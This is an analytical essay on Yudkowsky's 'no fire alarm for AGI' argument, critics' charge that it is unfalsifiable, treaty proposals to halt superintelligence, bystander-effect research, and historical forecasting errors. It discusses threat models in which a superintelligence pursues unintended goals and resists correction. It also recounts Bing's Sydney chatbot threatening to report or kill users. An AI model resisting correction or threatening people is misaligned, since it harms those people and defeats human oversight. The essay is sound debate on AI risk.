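# The "no fire alarm for AGI" argument and the charge that it cannot be proved wrong

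## Where the argument comes from and what it is used for

The "no fire alarm" argument is that no sign everyone accepts will appear before very powerful AI arrives, so people who wait for one will act too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made it to fellow researchers in October 2017, and campaigners now make it to governments. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban the most powerful kind of AI instead of "waiting for another warning shot", meaning a harmful event that shows how much worse could follow. Critics ask what could show people like Miotti that they are wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the theory behind such demands makes definite predictions only about machines that do not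 exist yet. They called it "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing observable today would count against it.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for the ban. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their own critics expect their work to destroy the world.

Both sides use three terms in roughly the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research. Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. This is hard because engineers adjust a huge network of numbers until a modern AI's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims into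 it, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what aims the finished system has. MIRI's *The Problem* describes AIs made this way as "grown".

### The essay of October 2017

Yudkowsky has worked on AGI since 2001, and many people in the field count him among its founders. AI researchers often responded to his worries by saying that AGI was so far away that nobody could do useful work on alignment yet. He replied in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He thought their response implied an unstated plan to start work at some later time, which would require a signal to everybody that the time had come. Yudkowsky asked what that signal would be and could find no candidate.

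The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay alludes to an experiment in which students mostly sat still in a room filling with smoke if the people around them sat still too. He argued that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, but that it lets people leave without looking foolish. He granted that there would be real evidence before AGI arrived, but he expected people to be able to argue about it right up to the end. He gave five reasons, drawn from the history of flight and nuclear fission and from the way AI experts make forecasts. When MIRI announced the essay in its newsletter, the staff highlighted his prediction that people will "occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end", meaning that they would stay about as unsure as they were in 2017 of how many discoveries still separated them from AGI.

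He asked little of his readers and did not mention a treaty. He suggested that researchers who meant to take up alignment "later" spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for aligning an AGI, then publish it, so that they would at least feel embarrassed if it was bad. If he was wrong about the alarm, a researcher who took this advice would lose only a few hours a year. He closed with a list of research guides, a fellowship and a job board.

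In one passage, Yudkowsky argued that institutions that ignore a danger thirty years off will not start behaving sensibly when another sign arrives, because the faults that made them ignore it will remain. He called this the law of continued failure and applied it to governments as well as scientists.

### From research to treaties

The argument entered world politics in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its strongest model, and an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training stronger ones for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed because the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments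 or armies. He also wanted a falling cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, a record of every sale of GPUs (the chips used for training), and states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Yudkowsky's reason for not waiting had also changed. In 2017 he accepted that the few people at the forefront of a project would see AGI coming. Enrico Fermi, for example, thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely in 1939 but no longer doubted it in the last months before he built the first reactor. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky found it "imaginable" that a laboratory would cross a critical line without noticing, so even the builders might get no warning. He added two days later that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options.

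MIRI as a whole moved the same way. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the former research institute's top priority was now public communication and policy change. The staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop. In December 2024 MIRI published its full case in *The Problem*, which uses the old argument to support a change in policy. It says "wait and see" is "probably not survivable" because AI moves fast and nobody can predict the point of no return. MIRI asks for a worldwide ban, and first of all for an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, legal powers and chain of command that a shutdown would need. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction without such a policy above 90%.

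Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a wide public in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement has a page titled *Will there be warning shots?*, where their answer is "Maybe". They advise against waiting for a clear warning, and they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses. This restates the law of continued failure.

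The wording has softened. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that there was not going to be a fire alarm, "Period." In 2025 he and Soares wrote that a clear warning shot "may never come" and might not have the hoped-for effect if it did. The statements differ slightly in subject, since the earlier one is about a sign that makes the approach of AGI common knowledge, so that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, and the later one is about an alarming event. But "may never come" is much easier to defend and much harder to refute, which critics could fairly hold against it.

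By 2026 people working on AI policy were routinely using the argument. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a series of possible shocks, including a pandemic made with AI's help and a cyberattack on essential services. It concludes that quite possibly none of them would produce the right response, and that policymakers should therefore act now.

### What treaty advocates ask for

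The most detailed proposal is the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members move their AI chips into declared data centres and let other members check how they are used. The coalition would monitor training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Each unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict some kinds of research and press non-members to join, with sanctions and visa bans if necessary. People could keep using existing AI during the halt, which might last for decades.

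The drafters write that they do not know when the world might pass a point of no return, and they give this as their reason for a design that stops all work advancing general AI, not just the work that looks dangerous.

Others besides MIRI want a ban on superintelligence. One signatory, writing for the British defence institute RUSI, recalled joining Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people in a call to prohibit it until there is scientific consensus on it. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a ban in September 2026. More than 70 members of both houses then asked the prime minister to back the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government declined to support it. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar ban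 in the US Congress (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

Some advocates of a deal want less. Under the plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spreads the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Not all of these people rely on the fire alarm argument. Sanders, as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which does not depend on any view about warning signs. Critics direct the charge of unfalsifiability at the advocates whose case rests on the risk of extinction.

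### The argument and the reply, step by step

The following outline is put together from the works above, because Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues do not set out their case as a numbered list.

A1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will very probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, and everyone will die.

A2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let people correct it, so nobody could learn from that mistake and try again, and any safeguard has to work beforehand.

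A3. Nobody knows how far off the point of no return is.

A4. Before that point there will be no sign so clear that everyone accepts it and knows that the others accept it.

A5. A smaller AI disaster may never happen, and if one does, governments may draw the wrong lesson from it.

A6. A halt takes time to organise, and delay makes it harder.

A7. So governments should agree on a halt now, on the evidence they already have.

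Only A3 and A4 come straight from the 2017 essay. A5 builds on the essay's law of continued failure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon, after which the AI companies could argue that the world needs better AI, faster, to defend itself. A6 comes from the treaty drafters, who argue that chips will spread and that AI may begin to speed up its own development. A1 and A2 come from MIRI's work on alignment, and the argument depends mostly on them because A4 by itself gives a government no reason to be afraid.

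The reply below follows Barnett and colleagues, whose essay is the fullest version of it.

R1. A theory earns belief by making predictions that could turn out false, and a drastic policy needs a theory that has earned it.

R2. The theory behind A1 makes no such predictions about the AI systems that exist, only about future ones.

R3. Its defenders can absorb whatever today's AI does. They put friendly behaviour down to training and count bad behaviour as confirmation.

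R4. AI will gain power gradually. For some time it will be able to cause trouble but not to take over, and people will find and fix its faults, as they did with cars and aircraft.

R5. So A1 and A2 lack support, and they give governments no good ground for a halt.

The reply does not address A4. Barnett and colleagues criticize the book and do not discuss the 2017 essay. They write that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, but they want a theory that makes definite predictions about weaker systems. A4 becomes provocative when read alongside R2 and R3, because an advocate who expects all early evidence to be disputable can seem to have excused the theory from its tests in advance.

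The two lists conflict most directly at R4. If a long middle period comes, A2 loses much of its force, and there will be more evidence than A3 and A4 suggest. Yudkowsky has denied that a slow pace would help. In the comments under *The Problem* on LessWrong, he compared AI to a dragon raised inside a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, its keeper must judge from a harmless young dragon how a grown one will behave, and must be right the first time. One commenter replied that the mere difference between a safe setting and a dangerous one proves little, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, Yudkowsky would need to show that becoming able to take over changes an AI in the respects that matter.

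## A fire alarm, smoke and a warning shot

In step A4 of their case, the advocates claim that no sign everyone accepts will come before the point of no return. Yudkowsky chose the fire alarm metaphor to distinguish this from the easily confused claim that there will be no evidence at all.

Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now acceptable. An alarm can do this even if it is weak evidence of a fire, and he thinks smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence than the alarm.

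Smoke is real but disputable evidence of danger. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Some people had predicted that AI would master Go only shortly before AGI. Yudkowsky looked at how the program worked and concluded that existing techniques were more general than he had thought. Anyone could answer that Go had merely turned out to be easier than it looked, as chess had when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky wrote that records from a thousand Earths might show whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have only one Earth, so people can keep arguing about what AlphaGo's win means.

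A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people take to show a larger danger. It has to be an incident, whereas smoke can be just a test score or a research paper.

One event can be smoke, a warning shot and a fire alarm. If an AI system broke into a hospital network and shut it down for a week, the records of what it did would be smoke, because experts could argue about whether it was pursuing a goal of its own or carrying out a badly worded instruction. The incident would be a warning shot for those who concluded from it that stronger systems would do worse. It would be a fire alarm only if ministers in several countries each knew that the others had drawn the same conclusion and would not laugh at a drastic response.

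### No sign, no agreed sign, no sign in time

People on both sides slide between three different claims.

"No sign" means that nothing observable will point to the danger beforehand. Yudkowsky does not claim this, but he comes close once, when he assigns significant probability to a future in which outsiders see very little until AGI exists, just as most of the world knew nothing of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima.

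"No agreed sign" is the claim he defends, and the one that A4 carries over from the essay.

Under "no sign in time", agreement is possible but would come too late. Yudkowsky grants that the signs might become blatant very near the end, making it respectable to say AGI is ten years off. He thinks that anyone who waited for that would find little they could still do.

A critic who points to the large and growing body of evidence about AI answers only the claim that there will be no sign. A campaigner who tells a minister that there will be no warning is making that same claim, and the 2017 essay does not support it. If wide agreement did arrive, a defender of the argument could retreat to the claim that no sign came in time. That could be reasonable, but nobody could check it until afterwards, because nobody knows how much time is left or how long a halt would take.

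"Agreed" is also ambiguous. When a fire alarm goes off, people can agree that it is fine to leave even though many of them think it is a drill. Yudkowsky describes his missing alarm both as an unmistakable sign of AGI that everyone accepts and as a moment when people can talk about AGI being imminent without fear of looking stupid. The second standard is much easier to meet, because respected scientists could make a worry respectable by voicing it, even if the science were no more settled than before. Whether later events refuted the essay depends a good deal on which standard one uses.

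### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the experiment behind the fire alarm metaphor. The two social psychologists had students fill in a questionnaire while artificial white smoke came into the room through a vent, to see how many would report it.

Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. In a third version, three real subjects sat together, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups.

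The third result is the most striking, because a group has three chances to produce a report. If each member had behaved as people did when alone, and independently of the others, each would have had a 25% chance of staying put. All three would have stayed put in 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of groups, so a little over 98% should have contained at least one person who spoke up. Latané and Darley got 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance does not explain a gap that large. Even if the true reporting rate for people alone were only 50%, three or fewer of eight independent groups would produce a report only about once in 800 tries.

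Only three of the 24 students in the eight groups had reported the smoke by the end of the experiment, and one of them did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

Pluralistic ignorance helps to explain this. People in a group privately doubt that all is well but take each other's calm as a sign that it is. Each student feels uneasy, keeps a straight face to avoid looking panicky, and glances at the others, who are doing the same. Each of the three sees two calm faces and feels reassured, although those faces are almost no evidence that all is well.

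The students lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose each of the three thinks there is a one in five chance of a fire and would leave if sure that the other two would find this sensible. They all stay, because none of them knows what the others think. In a small room the smoke itself is close to common knowledge, since everyone can see it and can see the others seeing it, but its meaning is not. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm bell helps because everyone has learned the same meaning for it.

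He offers a test for readers who feel too unsure about AI to act. They first imagine putting the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and thinks it right to carry out a certain policy at that point. If the second case feels very different from the first, uncertainty about the date of AGI was not what held them back.

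All this assumes that people in the experiment suspected a fire and were ashamed to show it. But the students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been fooling themselves, since company plainly did change what they did. Still, Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that calm companions change what people believe about the smoke, as well as making them embarrassed to react. If officials and researchers privately think the danger from AI is serious and keep quiet, a signal that it is acceptable to speak would free them to do so. If their colleagues' calm has honestly persuaded them that there is no danger,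 such a signal would do much less, and they would need better evidence.

### What later studies of bystanders found

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, a companion experiment published the same year, Darley and Latané (1968) had each participant overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed that they alone could hear it, and others that one or four more people were listening out of sight. The more listeners they thought there were, the more slowly they went for help. Participants could not see one another, so nobody could misread a calm face. Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that somebody else will deal with it. Believing that others are present can therefore slow people down without any pluralistic ignorance, and the smoke experiment may mix the two effects.

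Psychologists repeated the general finding many times, and it became known as the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. That is a modest effect, far smaller than the drop from 75% to 10% in the smoke-filled room.

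The bystander effect also shrinks when the danger is plain. In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. The literature review in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) also reports a weaker effect when people see the situation as dangerous or the attacker is present, but calls the overall influence of other bystanders unclear. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025), the effect does not hold in violent emergencies, and company can even make people more willing to step in.

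The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from surveillance cameras. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and three or four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of some intervention by 1.1. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, three people together were less likely to raise the alarm than one person alone. The finding also conflicts with the LessWrong post *Bystander Apathy*, which defines the effect as a failure of groups and not only of individuals.

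Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, and a gesture is much easier than a treaty. Still, the studies fit together fairly well. People seem to freeze in company mainly when they cannot tell what they are looking at, and a street fight is easier to interpret than vapour from a vent. Yudkowsky therefore cannot conclude that groups generally sit still in the face of danger. He can still argue that they freeze when the evidence is ambiguous, which is the part he needs most, because he claims that evidence about AGI will be ambiguous. The comparison with governments is loose, though, because the students were strangers with a few minutes to decide, whereas politicians and scientists have years to talk to each other, commission studies and change their minds.

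### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, centred the fullest reply to the 2017 essay on that last point. She is agnostic about whether a fire alarm for AGI will come, but argues that people do not need one, because hardly any danger has one.

Grace starts with literal fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant seated among actors did not leave even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a safety vest. She also collected a month's worth of Twitter posts about people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and student housing. None of this is strong evidence, because anyone who searches for people ignoring alarms will find them, and the televised participant sat with actors, who are harder to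 defy than confused strangers. But it does cast doubt on the idea that an alarm reliably makes leaving acceptable. And if alarms sometimes fail to produce common knowledge, they will have trouble producing it at other times, because each person who hears one knows that some people ignore them.

Grace guesses that fire alarms work in several ways at once. They wake people who are asleep. They give a cautious person something impersonal to point to, so that others don't have to trust that person's judgement. In schools and dormitories, people who ignore the alarm get in trouble with the authorities. The horrible noise also drives people out. Common knowledge may play some part, but most of the other mechanisms come in degrees, and she thinks AI already had some of them in 2021. Someone worried about AI could ask a sceptic to look at GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, or could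 mention that the median machine learning researcher in a survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace also notes that people design fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what people should do next, and that nobody had done this for AI.

Grace next argues from the history of climate change, the ozone layer, recombinant DNA, Covid, nuclear weapons and AI itself, where she finds a great deal of caution but no single moment that started it. Hiroshima comes nearest, but she doubts that it worked as an alarm, because Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

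In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Grace credits a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong support for the idea, with setting off a round of national bans. This fits her account of a small group's worry spreading outwards. But the worldwide treaty came in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a dramatic seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists were still arguing about the cause while governments negotiated, so the loss was smoke by Yudkowsky's definition, yet governments signed the treaty anyway. This could give advocates of a treaty on superintelligence some encouragement, although it is at odds with their doubts about whether governments respond to warnings.

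Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, fits her account better. In 1974, although nobody had fallen ill, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off from certain experiments. The following year, participants in a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work continue. Grace describes a few worried people, growing concern, and opposition from other scientists until the end. But it was an easy case, because the field was small, the pause was short, and those who paused gave up little.

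Grace draws her alternative picture from such cases, and calls it "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion". Someone in a room casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and says yes. A third goes to look. At each step people express slightly more concern than seemed acceptable at the step before, and watch how the others react. The first person to leave risks their reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving easier for the second and easier still for the third. In a large society, the worried may form a camp whose members admire each other and look down on those who stayed inside, and by then caution is no longer embarrassing within the camp.

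She also doubts how much the smoke experiment proves. The groups that stayed put were right, because there was no fire. Perhaps people alone are too jumpy and company calms them. Fear of seeming afraid may not be the main reason people stay put, since they find it just as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class or to wear a cape in the street. She accepts that observers make people less cautious, and advises correcting for that and continuing to read the evidence. But she rejects the inference that, since no alarm will come, a person who was inclined to do nothing about AGI should jump into action.

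Grace is right that people can act more and more as the evidence builds up, and that this is how they usually respond to risk. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote as if their only choices were to act now, while nervous and uncertain, or to wait for a signal that would never come.

An obvious objection is that, even if she is right about nearly all of this, the dance may not finish in time. Climate change is first on her own list, and emissions kept rising through decades of growing concern. Covid killed millions while governments and citizens traded impressions of how bad it was. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* on the night before it broke apart in 1986. In these cases concern built up without an alarm, as she describes, but too slowly. With the ozone layer, there was time for thirteen years to pass between the first paper and the treaty, and the layer can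 recover. Whether concern about AI can safely grow at that pace depends on A2 and A3, that is, on whether people can learn from a first mistake and how near the point of no return is. Neither the smoke experiment nor the history of CFCs can settle that. Grace herself concedes that the dance does not look "obviously up to the challenge".

### Sydney, and who decides what a warning shot is

If concern grows step by step, alarming incidents should add to it, but the essayist Gwern doubts that they will. Gwern's example is the chatbot that Microsoft released for its search engine Bing in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and it told some users that it would report them to the police or kill them, which many people found funny. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, written about a year and a half later, Gwern argues that there will be no warning shots because a warning shot is "a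 conclusion, not a fact or observation".

The argument starts from the meaning of "warning shot", an event in which nothing terrible happens. When soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls it a warning shot. So the event must be a failure, and an AI too weak to do harm will fail in ways that look clumsy or even sweet, like a small child who coldly threatens to murder a parent. We laugh at the child because we know that nearly all children grow up into decent adults, but we don't know that chatbots will turn out well. People still laughed at Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, set its lines to music and shared jokes about it, while the Microsoft manager in charge treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. When similar behaviour appeared in other companies' models, it was no longer news.

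Gwern therefore considers it circular to promise to take AI deception seriously after a warning shot, because the person promising is waiting for an event that will persuade them and has not said what it would look like. Similarly, some people who hear about near misses with nuclear weapons are horrified at how close the world came, while others point out that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945 and conclude that the danger was never great. Investigators of industrial accidents often find earlier incidents that nobody acted on, because each time nothing bad followed and people grew used to them. They call this the normalization of deviance.

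That seems right about the label, but the facts still matter. Sydney's threats either did or did not make it more likely that later chatbots would be dangerous, whatever people felt on reading them, and people can reason about that well or badly. A near miss supports both reactions to some extent, since it shows that a disaster could start and that something stopped it on that occasion. Which lesson is better depends on what stopped it. Sydney killed no one because it had no means of doing so, which is a poor reason to feel reassured about a system that does.

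Gwern is also too quick to treat "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as the same thing. An event can be a warning shot even if only one person takes it as a warning, but it is a fire alarm only if everybody knows that everybody else has taken it as one. Sydney was a warning shot to Gwern, but many other people took it as a joke, so it was never a fire alarm.

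## The reasons given for expecting no agreed sign

Gwern doubts that people will interpret an alarming incident correctly. Yudkowsky's reasons for A4 would hold even if they did, because he thinks observers can learn very little from the state of a technology about how near it is to success. If the experts cannot tell, they will disagree, and the public will have no agreement to follow. Four of his five reasons are about whether anyone could know when AGI will arrive, and the other, which compares AGI to aliens due to land in thirty years, is about when to start work.

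### Inventors who misjudged their own work

Yudkowsky claims that a major invention very often looks decades away five years before it appears, even to the people who are about to make it. He gives two examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew in December 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but he ran the first one in December 1942.

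The Wright story is true in outline, but the number is uncertain. The quotation site Quotewise gives fifty years, in Wilbur's own words from a 1908 speech. The brothers' biographer Fred C. Kelly, quoted in the blog post *It was encouraging to learn*, gives a thousand years, as does Time magazine. Wilbur elsewhere remembered saying only that men would not fly within the brothers' lifetime. All these accounts date from years later. According to Kelly, Wilbur made the remark on the way home from the 1901 glider tests, which had taught the brothers not to trust earlier experimenters. Orville later found this lesson encouraging in a way, since better data might still get them into the air. The remark therefore looks more like a tired man's gloom than a considered forecast, and by early 1903 the brothers were building a powered machine.

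People outside the workshop made far worse predictions. Sixty-nine days before the first flight, The New York Times suggested that a machine that really flew might take one to ten million years, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*.

Wilbur said in his speech that the shock of 1903 had made him avoid all predictions ever since, but he had made at least one. In a letter of January 1908 to Octave Chanute, a fellow engineer, he still held that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also mocked three aviation pioneers working in France who had predicted two years earlier that somebody there would surpass the brothers within three months. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Whether that was an independent solution is debatable, since French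 designers had heard a good deal about the Wrights' gliders, but Louis Blériot flew across the Channel the following year. Wright, the leading expert on flight, had overestimated how long his rivals would need, although they did take longer than they had predicted.

The Fermi story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled going with Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi why he had dismissed the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of one, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. This was early in 1939, within weeks of the news of nuclear fission reaching America. A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus released spare neutrons that could split others, and nobody had yet measured whether it did. By the spring, experiments at Columbia University, some of them Fermi's own, had shown that it does. In August, Albert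 Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain in the immediate future.

Fermi was that pessimistic for only weeks. More than three years before the reactor ran, several of the best-informed people already expected it to work. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission was fifty years away, but he admits he has lost the reference.

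Both anecdotes are famous because they are ironic, and this makes them a poor sample. Yudkowsky did not start from a list of inventions and then look up what the inventors had said. Examples that suggest the opposite lesson are easy to find. President Kennedy promised in 1961 that Americans would land on the Moon before the decade was out, and they did in 1969. The biologists who set out to read the human genome in 1990 allowed fifteen years and took thirteen. A British committee concluded in 1941 that the material for an atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was less than two years too early. Other forecasts were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

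Inventions that arrived later than predicted don't contradict Yudkowsky, who claims only that an invention feels equally far away whether it is fifty years off or two. Inventions that arrived on time are harder to reconcile with his argument. In each of those cases, the people in charge already knew that the principle worked and could list most of the remaining steps. Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in January 1939 each still lacked a fact that the whole project depended on. How much we can learn about AGI from this history therefore depends on whether its builders now are more like Fermi before the neutron measurements or more like Kennedy's engineers.

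### What the leaders know and outsiders don't

The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, but most people estimate it from what they know themselves. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone corrects for this. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, a physicist who hadn't heard of the project might still have said a working reactor was fifty years away.

AI companies keep some of their work secret too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote its observations on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the public release. It had ordinary access to the model and some information from the company. METR judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but for the broader picture it refers readers to a separate assessment that draws on much more internal information.

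For that assessment, METR spent three months inside Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR found Anthropic progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR black out the most compelling evidence. Outsiders therefore know the conclusion but cannot check it, which is close to what Yudkowsky described.

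One early reader of the essay replied that a large hidden lead ought to be visible in what researchers publish. If the secret work were far ahead, new papers would nearly always be better than an outsider expected, but this reader found that they disappointed about as often as they impressed. That was a reasonable argument in 2017, when the leading groups published most of their work, but it is weaker now. However, companies now sell their strong models to the public, often within weeks or months of finishing them, and they publish some figures about themselves. Patel notes that Anthropic reported its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders seem to be months behind, not several years behind like the physicists who knew nothing of the Chicago reactor.

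Insiders don't agree with one another either. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless somebody slows things down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Both men are far better informed than the average voter or minister, but if evidence that settles the question already exists, they have not both seen it.

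### Better tools, and a panel that fell silent

Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers misjudge the future because they spend their days struggling to make systems work. He asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate with modern tools to do in a week anything the field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. But researchers never feel things getting easier, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow work by hand.

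The recent history of AI in mathematics supports him. According to Patel, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. In October 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which an American institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Anyone who had predicted AI's progress in mathematics from the struggles of the 2023 models would have been badly wrong.

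This argument shows only that finding a problem very hard is a bad reason to say its solution is far off. It gives no reason to say that AGI is near, and some hard problems stay hard for a long time. One example is building robots that can do household chores, which came up in Yudkowsky's best-known piece of evidence about experts.

At a conference, a panel of eminent AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very distant. Yudkowsky asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a reader needs common sense to know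 that "it" is the trophy. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% of the schemas right, and the panellist was sure they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later, a new method reached 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no working model of progress in their field. He reasoned that if they could rule out AGI for ten years, they should easily be able to rule out much weaker capabilities for two years.

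Yudkowsky's logic is sound, but his question was harder than it looks. He asked for the *least* impressive thing that would be impossible within two years, so the panellists had to find the exact limit of what those years would bring. Someone who is sure that AGI is ten years off can rule it out within two without knowing where that limit lies. The panellists may also have stayed silent out of caution. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky himself says everyone knew that Hassabis might go and do whatever they named.

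The two hesitant answers also held up fairly well. Programs reached about 90% on Winograd schemas in the summer of 2019, so the panellist seems to have been right about the two years, though not by much. As for household robots, Patel asked Erdil at the end of November 2026 for his predictions for 2027. They included AI controlling robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, and AI being able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. Erdil thinks full automation is well over a decade away, and he had ready the kind of specific short-term forecasts that Yudkowsky had found missing in 2017.

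### Why milestones lose their force

People could agree to treat some impressive feat as the sign without being able to forecast the date, but Yudkowsky expects each feat to lose its significance once a machine performs it, because of a selection effect. Nobody knows exactly how hard a task is for a machine, and some tasks that seem to need general intelligence have a shortcut. Machines will tend to manage those first, so the first impressive tasks they perform will mostly be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated.

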